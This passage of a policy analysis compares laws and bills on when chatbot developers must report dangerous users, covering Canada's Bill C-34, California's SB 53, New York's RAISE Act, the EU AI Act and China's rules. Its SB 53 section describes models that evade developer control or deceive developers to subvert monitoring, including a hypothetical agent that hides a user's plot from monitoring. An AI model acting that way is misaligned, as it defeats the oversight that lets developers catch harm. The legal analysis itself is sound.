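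When users are a danger only to themselves, it is less clear whom to warn. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father blames Google's chatbot, Gemini, for his son's suicide. According to Lior's summary of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior suggests that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact.

None of these courts appears to have decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty to warn. A federal judge let a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed, but he decided only that the suit did not have to wait for a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

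### Publish the policies, or legislate?

Geist thinks Canada should make AI companies publish their policies before it makes them report more users. He accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but he thinks it is fairer to judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

He worries that a low standard would expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots. Internet companies handle people's texts, emails and stored documents too, so a rule based on what users write could cover almost all written expression.

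Geist would require companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and to publish yearly totals of what they give the police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He objects only to setting a legal standard before anyone knows how the companies decide now. Solomon needed a meeting to find out, which supports Geist's objection.

Giansante argues for legislation in an article for CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, which does not necessarily share her view. She argues that banning users enforces a company's own rules but does not protect the public. Banks and health professionals cannot choose their own thresholds for reporting danger, so she sees no reason why AI companies should. A company that wrongly stays silent also faces no enforceable consequences, which gives it an incentive not to report.

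She does not trust voluntary promises either. When she wrote in May, OpenAI had not explained how it would carry out the commitments in O'Leary's letter. She also rejects a proposal from two local chambers of commerce to ban children under 16 from using AI tools, because it would not settle what a company must do about a dangerous user of any age.

Her point about incentives was stronger in May than it is now. OpenAI faces the province's suit and 37 claims from victims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and it is referring about two users a day to law enforcement. Banks' experience suggests that a law penalizing companies for failing to report, but not for mistaken reports, could lead them to report too many users. However, a smaller developer that nobody has sued may feel little pressure to report, and a statute would bind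 it too.

Giansante does not say what should trigger the duty to report, though the trigger may matter more than whether the rule is a law or a company policy. If Canadian law in 2025 had required companies to report imminent and credible threats, OpenAI could have complied and still made the same decision about Van Rootselaar. Article 18 requires a report on suspicion alone, and the employees who wanted to call the police evidently had that suspicion.

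## Canada's bill on social media and chatbots

No Canadian law required OpenAI to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, but internet companies in Canada have had to report child sexual abuse material since December 2011. The federal government now proposes to deal with threats to life too, mainly by advising companies on when to call the police.

### The existing duty to report CSAM

The Parliament of Canada's *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child sexual abuse* (2011) applies to anyone who provides internet access, content hosting or email to the public. If someone tells a provider about a web address where CSAM may be available to the public, the provider must report the address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. If the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used its own service to commit a CSAM offence, it must notify the police. It can notify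 any police force in Canada, according to *Bill C-16* (2025), a guide to recent changes by the law firm Osler.

As in the United States, companies do not have to search for CSAM, and those that report in good faith are safe from lawsuits. The Canadian Act is weaker in other ways. A company must keep the related data for only 21 days after notifying the police, and must then destroy anything it would not normally keep. The maximum fine for a company's first offence is C$10,000, compared with at least US$600,000 for an American provider.

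Osler reports that many companies have read the Act as applying only to internet service providers in the narrow sense. Parliament passed amendments in 2026 to correct this, but they had not taken effect by June 21. The amended Act will cover messaging services and hosting "regardless of the originator of the content", which seems to include an AI company that stores images its own model has generated. A single police body will receive all notifications, and companies will have to keep the data for a year.

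But the amendments also narrow the duty to notify the police. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the duty will apply only if the material is stored on a computer in Canada that the company possesses or controls. Companies that report an offence under a foreign law will be exempt. An American AI developer that keeps its Canadian users' files in Virginia and reports to NCMEC will therefore not have to notify the Canadian police as well.

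### Guidelines instead of a duty

After the shooting, federal ministers threatened to extend reporting requirements beyond CSAM. Justice Minister Sean Fraser told OpenAI that the government would change the rules if the company did not quickly do so itself, The Logic reported. According to Global News, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national threshold for when every AI company must report, with consequences for those that did not.

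The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on June 10, would enact a Digital Safety Act for social media, chatbots and some other online services, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The Act would be among the first Canadian statutes to impose safety duties directly on chatbot operators, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

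The bill does not contain the binding threshold Eby wanted. Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information to provide and how to send it, but does not require operators to follow them. The Commission can fine an operator for breaking the Act, its regulations or an order. Section 83 does not list ignoring guidelines as a violation, so a company could decide never to notify the RCMP and owe no fine for that decision. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, makes reporting compulsory for hosting services.

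Section 128 further shows that the government chose not to impose a duty to report. Within three years of the section taking effect, the minister must begin a review of the Act, and the resulting report must recommend whether to oblige operators to notify the police. The report is due within a year of the review's end, so Parliament might not receive the recommendation until the 2030s.

If a victim sued a company for negligence, her lawyers could still cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does. The company would then have to explain why it had not followed them.

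### A lower threshold than OpenAI's

The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. OpenAI's test in 2025 was an "imminent and credible risk", but Section 17 does not require an imminent risk, a named victim or a plan. Suspicion is also a lower standard than the reasonable belief that triggers the CSAM duty, and the company need only suspect a *risk* of violence.

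Suppose a user tells a chatbot for several weeks how much he hates his colleagues, then asks how long police would take to reach his office. He gives no date and mentions no weapon. OpenAI might well have decided in 2025 that no attack was imminent, but his messages probably give reasonable grounds to suspect a risk.

Section 17 does not necessarily mean that the company should report him, though. The Commission has to describe the circumstances in which companies should report content of this kind, so it could advise reporting only users who also have a gun or a target. The low threshold determines which cases the guidelines may cover, and the Commission would decide which of these cases companies should report. It would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner first, and take freedom of expression and privacy into account.

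Threats of suicide fall outside section 17 because the danger must be to "another individual". So do fraud and most hacking.

### What a chatbot operator would have to do

Operators would not have to call the police, but under section 51, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human.

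This duty is hard to reconcile with section 12, which provides that operators need not "proactively search content" for harmful content, except that regulations may require them to block uploads of CSAM. In practice, a chatbot can interrupt a user who announces a murder only if its operator runs automated checks on all conversations for signs of violence. The duty may not formally conflict with section 12, because the bill's definition of harmful content covers things like incitement and terrorist propaganda, and a private confession of intent may be neither.

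Those checks are less intrusive than a search meant to help the police. The model has to process the message anyway, and section 51 does not require any employee to read it. A novelist whose dialogue triggers the software would see a crisis line's phone number, which is annoying but much better than a police visit. The danger is that an operator with a system for detecting violent intentions will know about many more users it could report.

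Section 52 might let the Commission create a real duty to report. Operators must implement any measures that regulations prescribe "to address situations" in which a user expresses such an intention, and telling the police is an obvious way to do that. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A company would have a good argument against such a regulation. Section 17 of the bill deals with police reports separately and tells the minister to advise later on whether to make them compulsory, which would make little sense if the Commission could do so immediately. If a court still upheld the regulation, the result would be odd, because the bill requires the Commission to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing voluntary guidelines but not before making this binding rule. The Commission would still have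 to publish a draft of the rule for comment.

A regulation under section 52 would also cover fewer people than the guidelines. It could apply only when a user expresses an intention, whereas the guidelines could cover a user whose messages merely raise a suspicion. Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and a company could reasonably argue that describing a scenario does not express an intention.

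### Publishing the criteria and the numbers

On police referrals, the bill requires only disclosure. Under section 58, a chatbot operator must give the Commission a digital safety plan that describes the criteria and processes, "if any", by which it decides whether to notify the police. It must also state how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. An operator may have no criteria, but it would have to disclose that. Lying to the Commission is an offence, with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

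The operator must publish the plan but leave out the circumstances of its notifications and anything else about them that could prejudice an investigation. It may also leave out confidential technical or commercial information. Companies will probably try to withhold their detailed criteria as confidential, and if they succeed, the public may learn little more than OpenAI already discloses.

Even so, this is close to the disclosure that Michael Geist wanted after the shooting. A plan under section 58 would have to name the agencies that received referrals, which OpenAI's announcement did not do, but it would not have to show how the cases turned out. In a later review, the minister would have to consult the RCMP and then assess whether companies' measures were effective, so some evidence of that might emerge years later.

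The bill requires a social media operator that removes content inciting violence to preserve it and the related data for a year, but chatbot operators have no equivalent duty when they ban a user. If a company banned a user without telling the police and then deleted her conversations, investigators might not be able to recover them after an attack eight months later.

### Which services the bill covers

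The bill excludes basic internet connectivity, so a carrier has no duties for the connection it sells. It also excludes private messaging on social media. If a man tells a friend in a direct message that he will shoot his manager, the platform has no duties under the Act concerning that message. The exclusion does not apply to chatbots, so an operator must interrupt him if he types the same words to its chatbot. The difference is defensible because the friend can call the police, but many users regard the two conversations as equally private.

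(On a literal reading, the exclusion removes only an operator's duties. Since section 17 gives operators no duty, the Commission might still advise them to report private messages that they happen to learn about.)

To count as a "chatbot service" under the bill, a service must communicate over the internet through a website or application open to the public in Canada. It must hold human-like conversations whose content its developer has not fully determined in advance. It must also be "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. ChatGPT meets this last condition even when a customer uses it only for recipes, because other people confide in it for months, which shows that it can be used this way.

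| Product | Is it a chatbot service? |
|---|---|
| A general chatbot open to the public | Yes |
| A coding agent open to the public | Arguable; it depends on whether users can get it to act as a companion |
| A model that a business builds into its own public chatbot | The business's chatbot probably is; the model supplied to the business probably isn't |
| A chatbot for a company's own staff | No, because the public cannot use it |
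| A model that runs entirely on the user's device | No, because it does not communicate over the internet |

Coding agents are the hardest case. Most run on general-purpose models that will also discuss personal matters, such as a user's divorce. If that is enough, the agent counts as a chatbot service even though nobody bought it for companionship. Its developer could avoid this by training it to refuse personal conversations, and would then have no duty to interrupt a user who announced an attack. Australia's standards create a similar oddity by making the duty to report depend on what a model can produce. The Canadian cabinet could exempt AI systems that serve only a specified purpose, such as programming, but an agent that also discusses personal matters might not qualify.

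When a business builds a public service on another company's model, the duties fall on whoever "operates" the service. If a bank used a frontier model in its customer assistant, and the assistant could simulate a relationship, the bank would probably be the operator. The guidelines would then be addressed to the bank, even though the developer might be the only company with the staff and software to recognise a threat.

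A product that meets the definition is regulated only if it has enough users or the cabinet designates it as posing a significant risk of harm. The bill leaves the user threshold to later regulations, so nobody can yet say which companion apps would be covered.

### Objections from both sides

Before the bill was introduced, British Columbia's minister for AI, Rick Glumac, called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns or credible risks, in a statement from the B.C. government (2026). The day after it was introduced, Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, welcomed the bill but objected that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police. The federal culture minister, Marc Miller, had told her that the government intended to use guidelines, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill,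 despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Sharma's objection is strongest for companies under less public pressure than OpenAI, since they could ignore the guidelines with few consequences. The Criminal Code change she requested in September would not solve this problem. It concerns responsibility for what AI does, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Tumbler Ridge* (2026). A company could therefore be liable for its chatbot's replies and still have no duty to report the user who received them.

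Civil-liberties groups fear that the bill already goes too far. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF 2026) objects to its "unspecified" monitoring and crisis-intervention duties for chatbots and to the Commission's broad powers. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, published in the Epoch Times, predicts that companies will treat section 58 as encouragement to send sensitive conversations to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's authorisation to get them.

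Critics also point to the bill's multimillion-dollar fines, though mainly in the debate about hate speech, where they expect platforms to remove lawful posts to be safe. The argument is weaker for police reports, since the bill sets no fine for failing to make one. But a company whose referral numbers are public may not want to report fewer users than its competitors, and the bill has no penalty for reporting an innocent user. If the Commission made reporting compulsory under section 52, companies would face the same lopsided incentives as American banks, which file reports whenever they are in doubt. The CSAM statute gives companies a safe harbour for their reports, but the bill has none for reports of threats, so the risk of a lawsuit from a reported user might restrain companies a little.

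### The Charter

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search and seizure by the state. The government's Charter Statement, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists this right among those the bill engages. According to the statement, a law authorising a search or seizure must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary.

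The statement appeared in October, more than four months after the bill, and mostly repeats one for an earlier online-harms bill, as Geist noted in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (2026). He says the new part is the assessment of the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the age checks it requires. The earlier bill died in January 2025, a year before the shooting, so the repeated passages presumably do not address police reports about chatbot users.

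Voluntary guidelines are probably easier to defend than the duty British Columbia wanted. If a company chooses to send a conversation to the RCMP, the government can argue that the state did not search anything, whereas it would more likely have to show that the compulsion is reasonable if a statute required the company to send it. American courts make a similar distinction in cases about CSAM scanning. The guidelines would not remove the problem entirely, because an official body would still be telling companies what to hand over, and the Supreme Court of Canada has recognised that people can reasonably expect privacy in their electronic communications.

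The Commission's reporting threshold also affects freedom of expression. This freedom covers a short story about a school shooting, though the Charter Statement notes that it does not cover threats of violence. The lower the threshold, the more such stories providers will send to the RCMP.

### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. He told the committee he was open to amendments and mentioned Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill, but the debate has mostly concerned the age ban and the definition of hate speech. MediaPolicy.ca does not include a duty to report threats among the main amendments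 it expects.

If the bill passes, its provisions will take effect on dates that the cabinet chooses. Mondaq points out that the cabinet must also appoint the Commission's members and give it a head office before the Commission can start work. The bill sets no deadline for the guidelines, so Canadian companies will have to keep relying on their own criteria for some time.

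## Laws written for AI developers

Canada's bill would advise chatbot operators on when to call the police. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable AI models, but these laws mostly require developers to report incidents to a regulator, not to report users to the police. China requires chatbot providers to report users who break the law.

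### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order on AI.

These companies must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

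- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

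A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

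The developer's report to the Office of Emergency Services includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name a user.

A second duty has a shorter deadline. When a critical safety incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill described the recipient as "the appropriate law enforcement authority". The final wording is broader, so a developer that learned of a released pathogen could presumably tell a public health agency instead.

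The police may also learn of an incident indirectly, because the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General can pass reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office must publish anonymised annual summaries, the first due on January 1, 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

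### Can a user's plan be an incident?

Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer's staff find the conversation while he is still buying the ingredients. The model has given expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill more than 50 people, so there is a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 counts only "harm resulting from the materialization" of such a risk, and since nobody has been hurt, it does not require the developer to report him to anyone.

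The 24-hour duty doesn't cover this case, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and no such incident has happened yet. The duty can still help prevent further harm after an incident, though it may seem odd that a duty to warn of imminent death applies only once people have died. For example, the user might have released half of his nerve agent and kept the rest, or someone who stole a model's weights might have injured one person and be about to injure more.

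Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, and it might cover a few plots. Suppose a user delegates a plot to an AI agent and tells it to hide its activity from the developer's monitoring. If the agent obeys, the model has arguably used deception to subvert the monitoring. The developer would then have to report the incident even if no one had been hurt, and within 24 hours if an attack seemed imminent. If the user instead fooled the monitoring himself, by pretending to write a thriller, the developer would have no such duty.

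SB 53's definition of a reportable incident does not cover ordinary violence. The law was in force at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but Jesse Van Rootselaar used guns, and ChatGPT did not help her with a weapon of mass destruction or act on its own. On the known facts, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the shooting, even after it happened.

This is a reasonable limit for a law meant to show the state what new models can do, and an emergency management office is a poor place to send thousands of worrying conversations. The limit is harder to defend in the nerve agent case, because preventing mass-casualty attacks is the Act's own purpose. A plot that the developer discovers in time is at most a near miss, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that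 found no duty to report near misses in either.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers have no duties under it yet.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of a critical safety incident and a catastrophic risk almost word for word, so the nerve agent plot falls outside this law too. The Act also imposes the same 24-hour duty to tell an appropriate authority.

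The ordinary deadline is much shorter. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot wait to finish its own investigation. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other government bodies as it sees fit.

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but the penalties section does not cover them. Victims cannot sue under the Act. The Act also leaves developers' other legal duties intact, so reporting an incident to New York would not excuse a company from reporting CSAM to NCMEC.

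Other states may follow. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, repeats California's reasons for requiring timely incident reports almost verbatim.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

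The threshold for reporting is much lower than in California. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to even one person's death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

If OpenAI's chatbot helped a user in Lyon plan to shoot his former manager, and the user then killed the manager, OpenAI might well have to report the death to the AI Office because the model would have contributed to it indirectly. Article 55 would not require OpenAI to report anything before the attack.

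A voluntary code of practice gives developers more precise deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The ten-day deadline is far too slow for police trying to stop a killer, though it is reasonable for a regulator investigating why a model helped him.

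*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the code demands extensive measures to prevent it. Preventing misuse mostly means stopping a model from giving dangerous help, which a developer can do without reporting the user to the police. The EU has delayed the Act's separate duties on "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, but the delay does not affect Article 55.

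| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | A serious incident, which can be a single death |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
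| How fast? | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; mostly two to 15 days under the code |
| Must the developer tell the police? | Perhaps, within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same as in California | Not under this article |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No; from January 1, 2027 | Yes |

In Europe, the duty to report a planned killing comes from Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, so it applies to a chatbot's provider only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

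### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no domestic frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, Kenya and Nigeria, as of the end of July 2026. They looked at risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

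Reporting duties mostly use channels set up under older regulations. They therefore fall on companies that a regulator already supervised for other reasons, such as platforms and firms that use AI, and rarely on the company that built the model. If a bank's chatbot caused serious harm, for example, the bank might have to tell its financial regulator, while the model's developer might not have to report it to anyone.

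The prohibitions Schwab and colleagues found concern what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They conclude that enforcement has to wait until harm occurs. SB 53's definition has the same problem.

The researcher Anton Leicht thinks such countries can do little to constrain frontier developers and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Even if he is right, that limit matters less for police reports than for rules on training. A country can require a company in San Francisco to report death threats by the country's residents without influencing how the company builds its models. Canada's bill, for instance, applies to whoever operates the chatbot.

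### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied to public chatbots and similar services since August 15, 2023. Article 14 requires providers to report illegal content, and users' illegal activity through the service, to the authorities when they discover it. For illegal content, the provider must also stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the model through further training or other means. For illegal activity by a user, the provider must also keep records, and must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service.

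The second duty is the broadest in any of the laws on AI developers. It applies even without a threat to life, an identifiable victim or an imminent attack. A Chinese provider that catches a user writing fraudulent emails must report the user, whereas an American provider needs an exception in the Stored Communications Act to be allowed to do so. The measures set no deadline in hours and do not specify which authority should receive the report.

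Article 14 extends an approach from earlier Chinese laws. Under the Counter-Terrorism Law, in force since 2016, telecoms and internet companies must supervise content to prevent the spread of terrorist and extremist material. When they find any, they must stop transmitting it, save the records, delete it and report it to the police or another authority. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 imposes a similar duty for all information that Chinese law prohibits. It also requires many online services to verify their users' real identities, so providers can usually name the user in a report.

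China combines a duty to report with a duty to monitor. EU law forbids a general duty to monitor, and the Fourth Amendment makes one risky for American prosecutors. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

In December 2025, Chinese regulators proposed a different response to users who threaten to harm themselves. Under their draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, an employee would take over the conversation when a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide, and the company would contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

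The main criticism of China's system is that "illegal" includes political speech. Article 4 of the 2023 measures prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. A provider could have the same duty to report a user who asks for help with a leaflet about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as one who asks for help with a bomb.

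The criticism also applies to some extent to other countries, although their criminal laws are narrower. A duty to report all illegal activity covers anything a legislature bans, including under laws that a later government adds. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is safer in this respect because it covers only threats to life or safety.

### American chatbot bills

American lawmakers introduced many bills on chatbots in 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the ones that are advancing under six headings: disclosure, age checks, content safety, harm prevention, data protection and liability. It has no separate heading for reports to the police. None of the better-known bills appears to require a company to report a user's threats to the police, although a more obscure one may.

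California's AB 1988, introduced in February 2026, comes fairly close to a duty to report. It concerns "credible crisis expressions", which the California State Assembly describes as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, a companion chatbot would have to encourage the user to seek human support and refer them to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statement in context and decided what to do.

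The moderator would decide "in accordance with the operator's policy". A company that never calls the police could therefore read a threat to kill someone, record it and let the conversation resume. The bill would at least mean that a person at the company knew about the threat. Canada's bill would make a chatbot break off such a conversation without requiring anyone to read it. This is better for the user's privacy but leaves the company less able to judge whether the user is serious.

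AB 1988 seems designed mainly to prevent suicide. From 2028, operators would have to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention annual statistics on users' crisis expressions and on pauses, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A user who twice threatened to shoot his manager would be counted in these statistics, but the manager would not be warned.

A second California bill, SB 1119, is meant to protect children from chatbots. An early California State Senate analysis describes obligations on operators, annual independent audits, and lawsuits by public prosecutors and children harmed by violations. Its summary of the bill mentions no duty to report users to the police. The advocacy group Encode AI supported that version, and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it.

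Bills in other states would punish companies for what their chatbots tell users. Ohio's bipartisan HB 524 would penalise developers whose models encourage people to harm themselves or others. The Ohio Suicide Prevention Foundation supports it, according to Cleveland.com's *Ohio bill threatens fines for AI chatbots that encourage harm* (2026). A few proposals would impose criminal liability, including one in Tennessee that involves a Class A felony, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026).

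A House bill introduced on June 25, 2026 would require frontier developers to report the dangerous capabilities of models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), although the article's title refers to "dangerous activity."

Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a broader bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove the incident reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A duty of care could help victims who argue that a company should have warned someone about a dangerous user, but only if the duty protected people other than the user.

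### Florida's proposal

In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's office opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. In the office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

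In September he proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI products take part in a crime. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the product, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Lawmakers cannot consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

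The published outline contains no duty to report users. A law based on it might still lead to more referrals, depending on what prosecutors would have to prove about the company's knowledge or intent. Uthmeier's office has not specified what that would be, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

His office also points to a man who allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and is accused of killing two University of South Florida doctoral students. If a company could be convicted for its chatbot's answer even if no one there knew of the conversation, it would have a strong reason to train the chatbot to refuse, and perhaps to search conversations for signs of crime. If prosecutors had to prove that the company knew, calling the police would be good evidence that it had not willingly taken part, but so would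 closing the account. The company could also protect itself by having its staff read as few conversations as possible.

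## Which duties fit a frontier AI developer

Outside China, a developer that suspects a user of planning a crime has to look mainly at laws written for other businesses.

| Law or bill | Who reports? | Which harms? | What degree of knowledge? | To whom? | How fast? | Penalty for silence | Protection for honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CSAM statute (§ 2258A) | Communication and remote computing services | CSAM, child sex trafficking, enticement | Actual knowledge of an apparent violation | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | Up to $1 million | Yes, unless the provider was reckless or worse |
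| EU Digital Services Act (Article 18) | Hosting services | Crimes that threaten life or safety | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | None |
| Australian Criminal Code (section 474.33) | Access providers, hosts, platforms | Perpetrators' recordings of extreme violence in Australia | Awareness of the material and reasonable grounds to believe it qualifies | Australian Federal Police | Within a reasonable time | Up to A$1.32 million | None |
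| US bank reporting rules | Banks | Suspicious transactions of at least $5,000 | Reason to suspect | FinCEN | 30 days; an immediate call if urgent | Fines that can exceed $100 million | Full |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger | Up to $3 million | Little needed, since the report concerns the developer's own model |
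| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed guidelines) | Chatbot and social media operators, by choice | Risk of death or serious injury to another person | Reasonable grounds to suspect | RCMP | Left to the guidelines | None | None |
| US emergency exception (§ 2702) | Communication and remote computing services, by choice | Danger of death or serious injury | Good-faith belief | American government bodies | No deadline | None | A defence if the user sues |

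Reporting duties are strongest when the material itself is illegal. A company that finds an image of child abuse, or a murderer's own video of the killing, can report it without knowing anything about the person who uploaded it. When a company has to predict what someone will do, legislators mostly permit or advise reporting rather than require it.

Article 18 is the main exception, but the largest platforms seem to have sent the German police very few notices, so the duty may be weak in practice. Banks also report on suspicion alone, though usually about a payment that someone has already made or attempted.

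### Three invented cases

Suppose a user tells a chatbot over several evenings that he wants to shoot people at his old school. He describes the door he would use but gives no date. If he lives in Ohio, nobody has to report him. The developer may tell the police under the emergency exception if it believes in good faith that the danger "requires disclosure without delay". The urgency is harder to argue without a date, although he could be planning to attack the next day.

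If he lives in Munich and the chat function counts as a hosting service, the developer must promptly tell the German police. In Canada, federal privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency but does not require it to, as Van Dort notes. Bill C-34 would add only advice. Australia's standard for AI services would not require a report, because an undated plan that grew out of a private grudge is neither an immediate threat nor pro-terror material.

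Suppose a small biotechnology company has built an assistant for its staff on a developer's model, and someone using the company's account starts asking how to make an animal virus spread between people. No general American law requires either company to report this. California's and New York's incident rules mostly apply only after someone is hurt. The developer may use the emergency exception if it honestly believes that lives are in danger, and the obvious recipient is the FBI, which DNA suppliers also contact. The biotechnology company knows which employee typed the questions, and it has more freedom to report them because the Stored Communications Act does not restrict an employer that runs a system for its own staff.

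In Europe, Article 18 would bind the developer only if it hosted the customer's data and suspected a crime. Vaccine researchers ask similar questions, so the developer would do better to check with the customer before reporting, as DNA suppliers do. It should ask someone responsible for biosafety, because the person who manages the account may have typed the questions.

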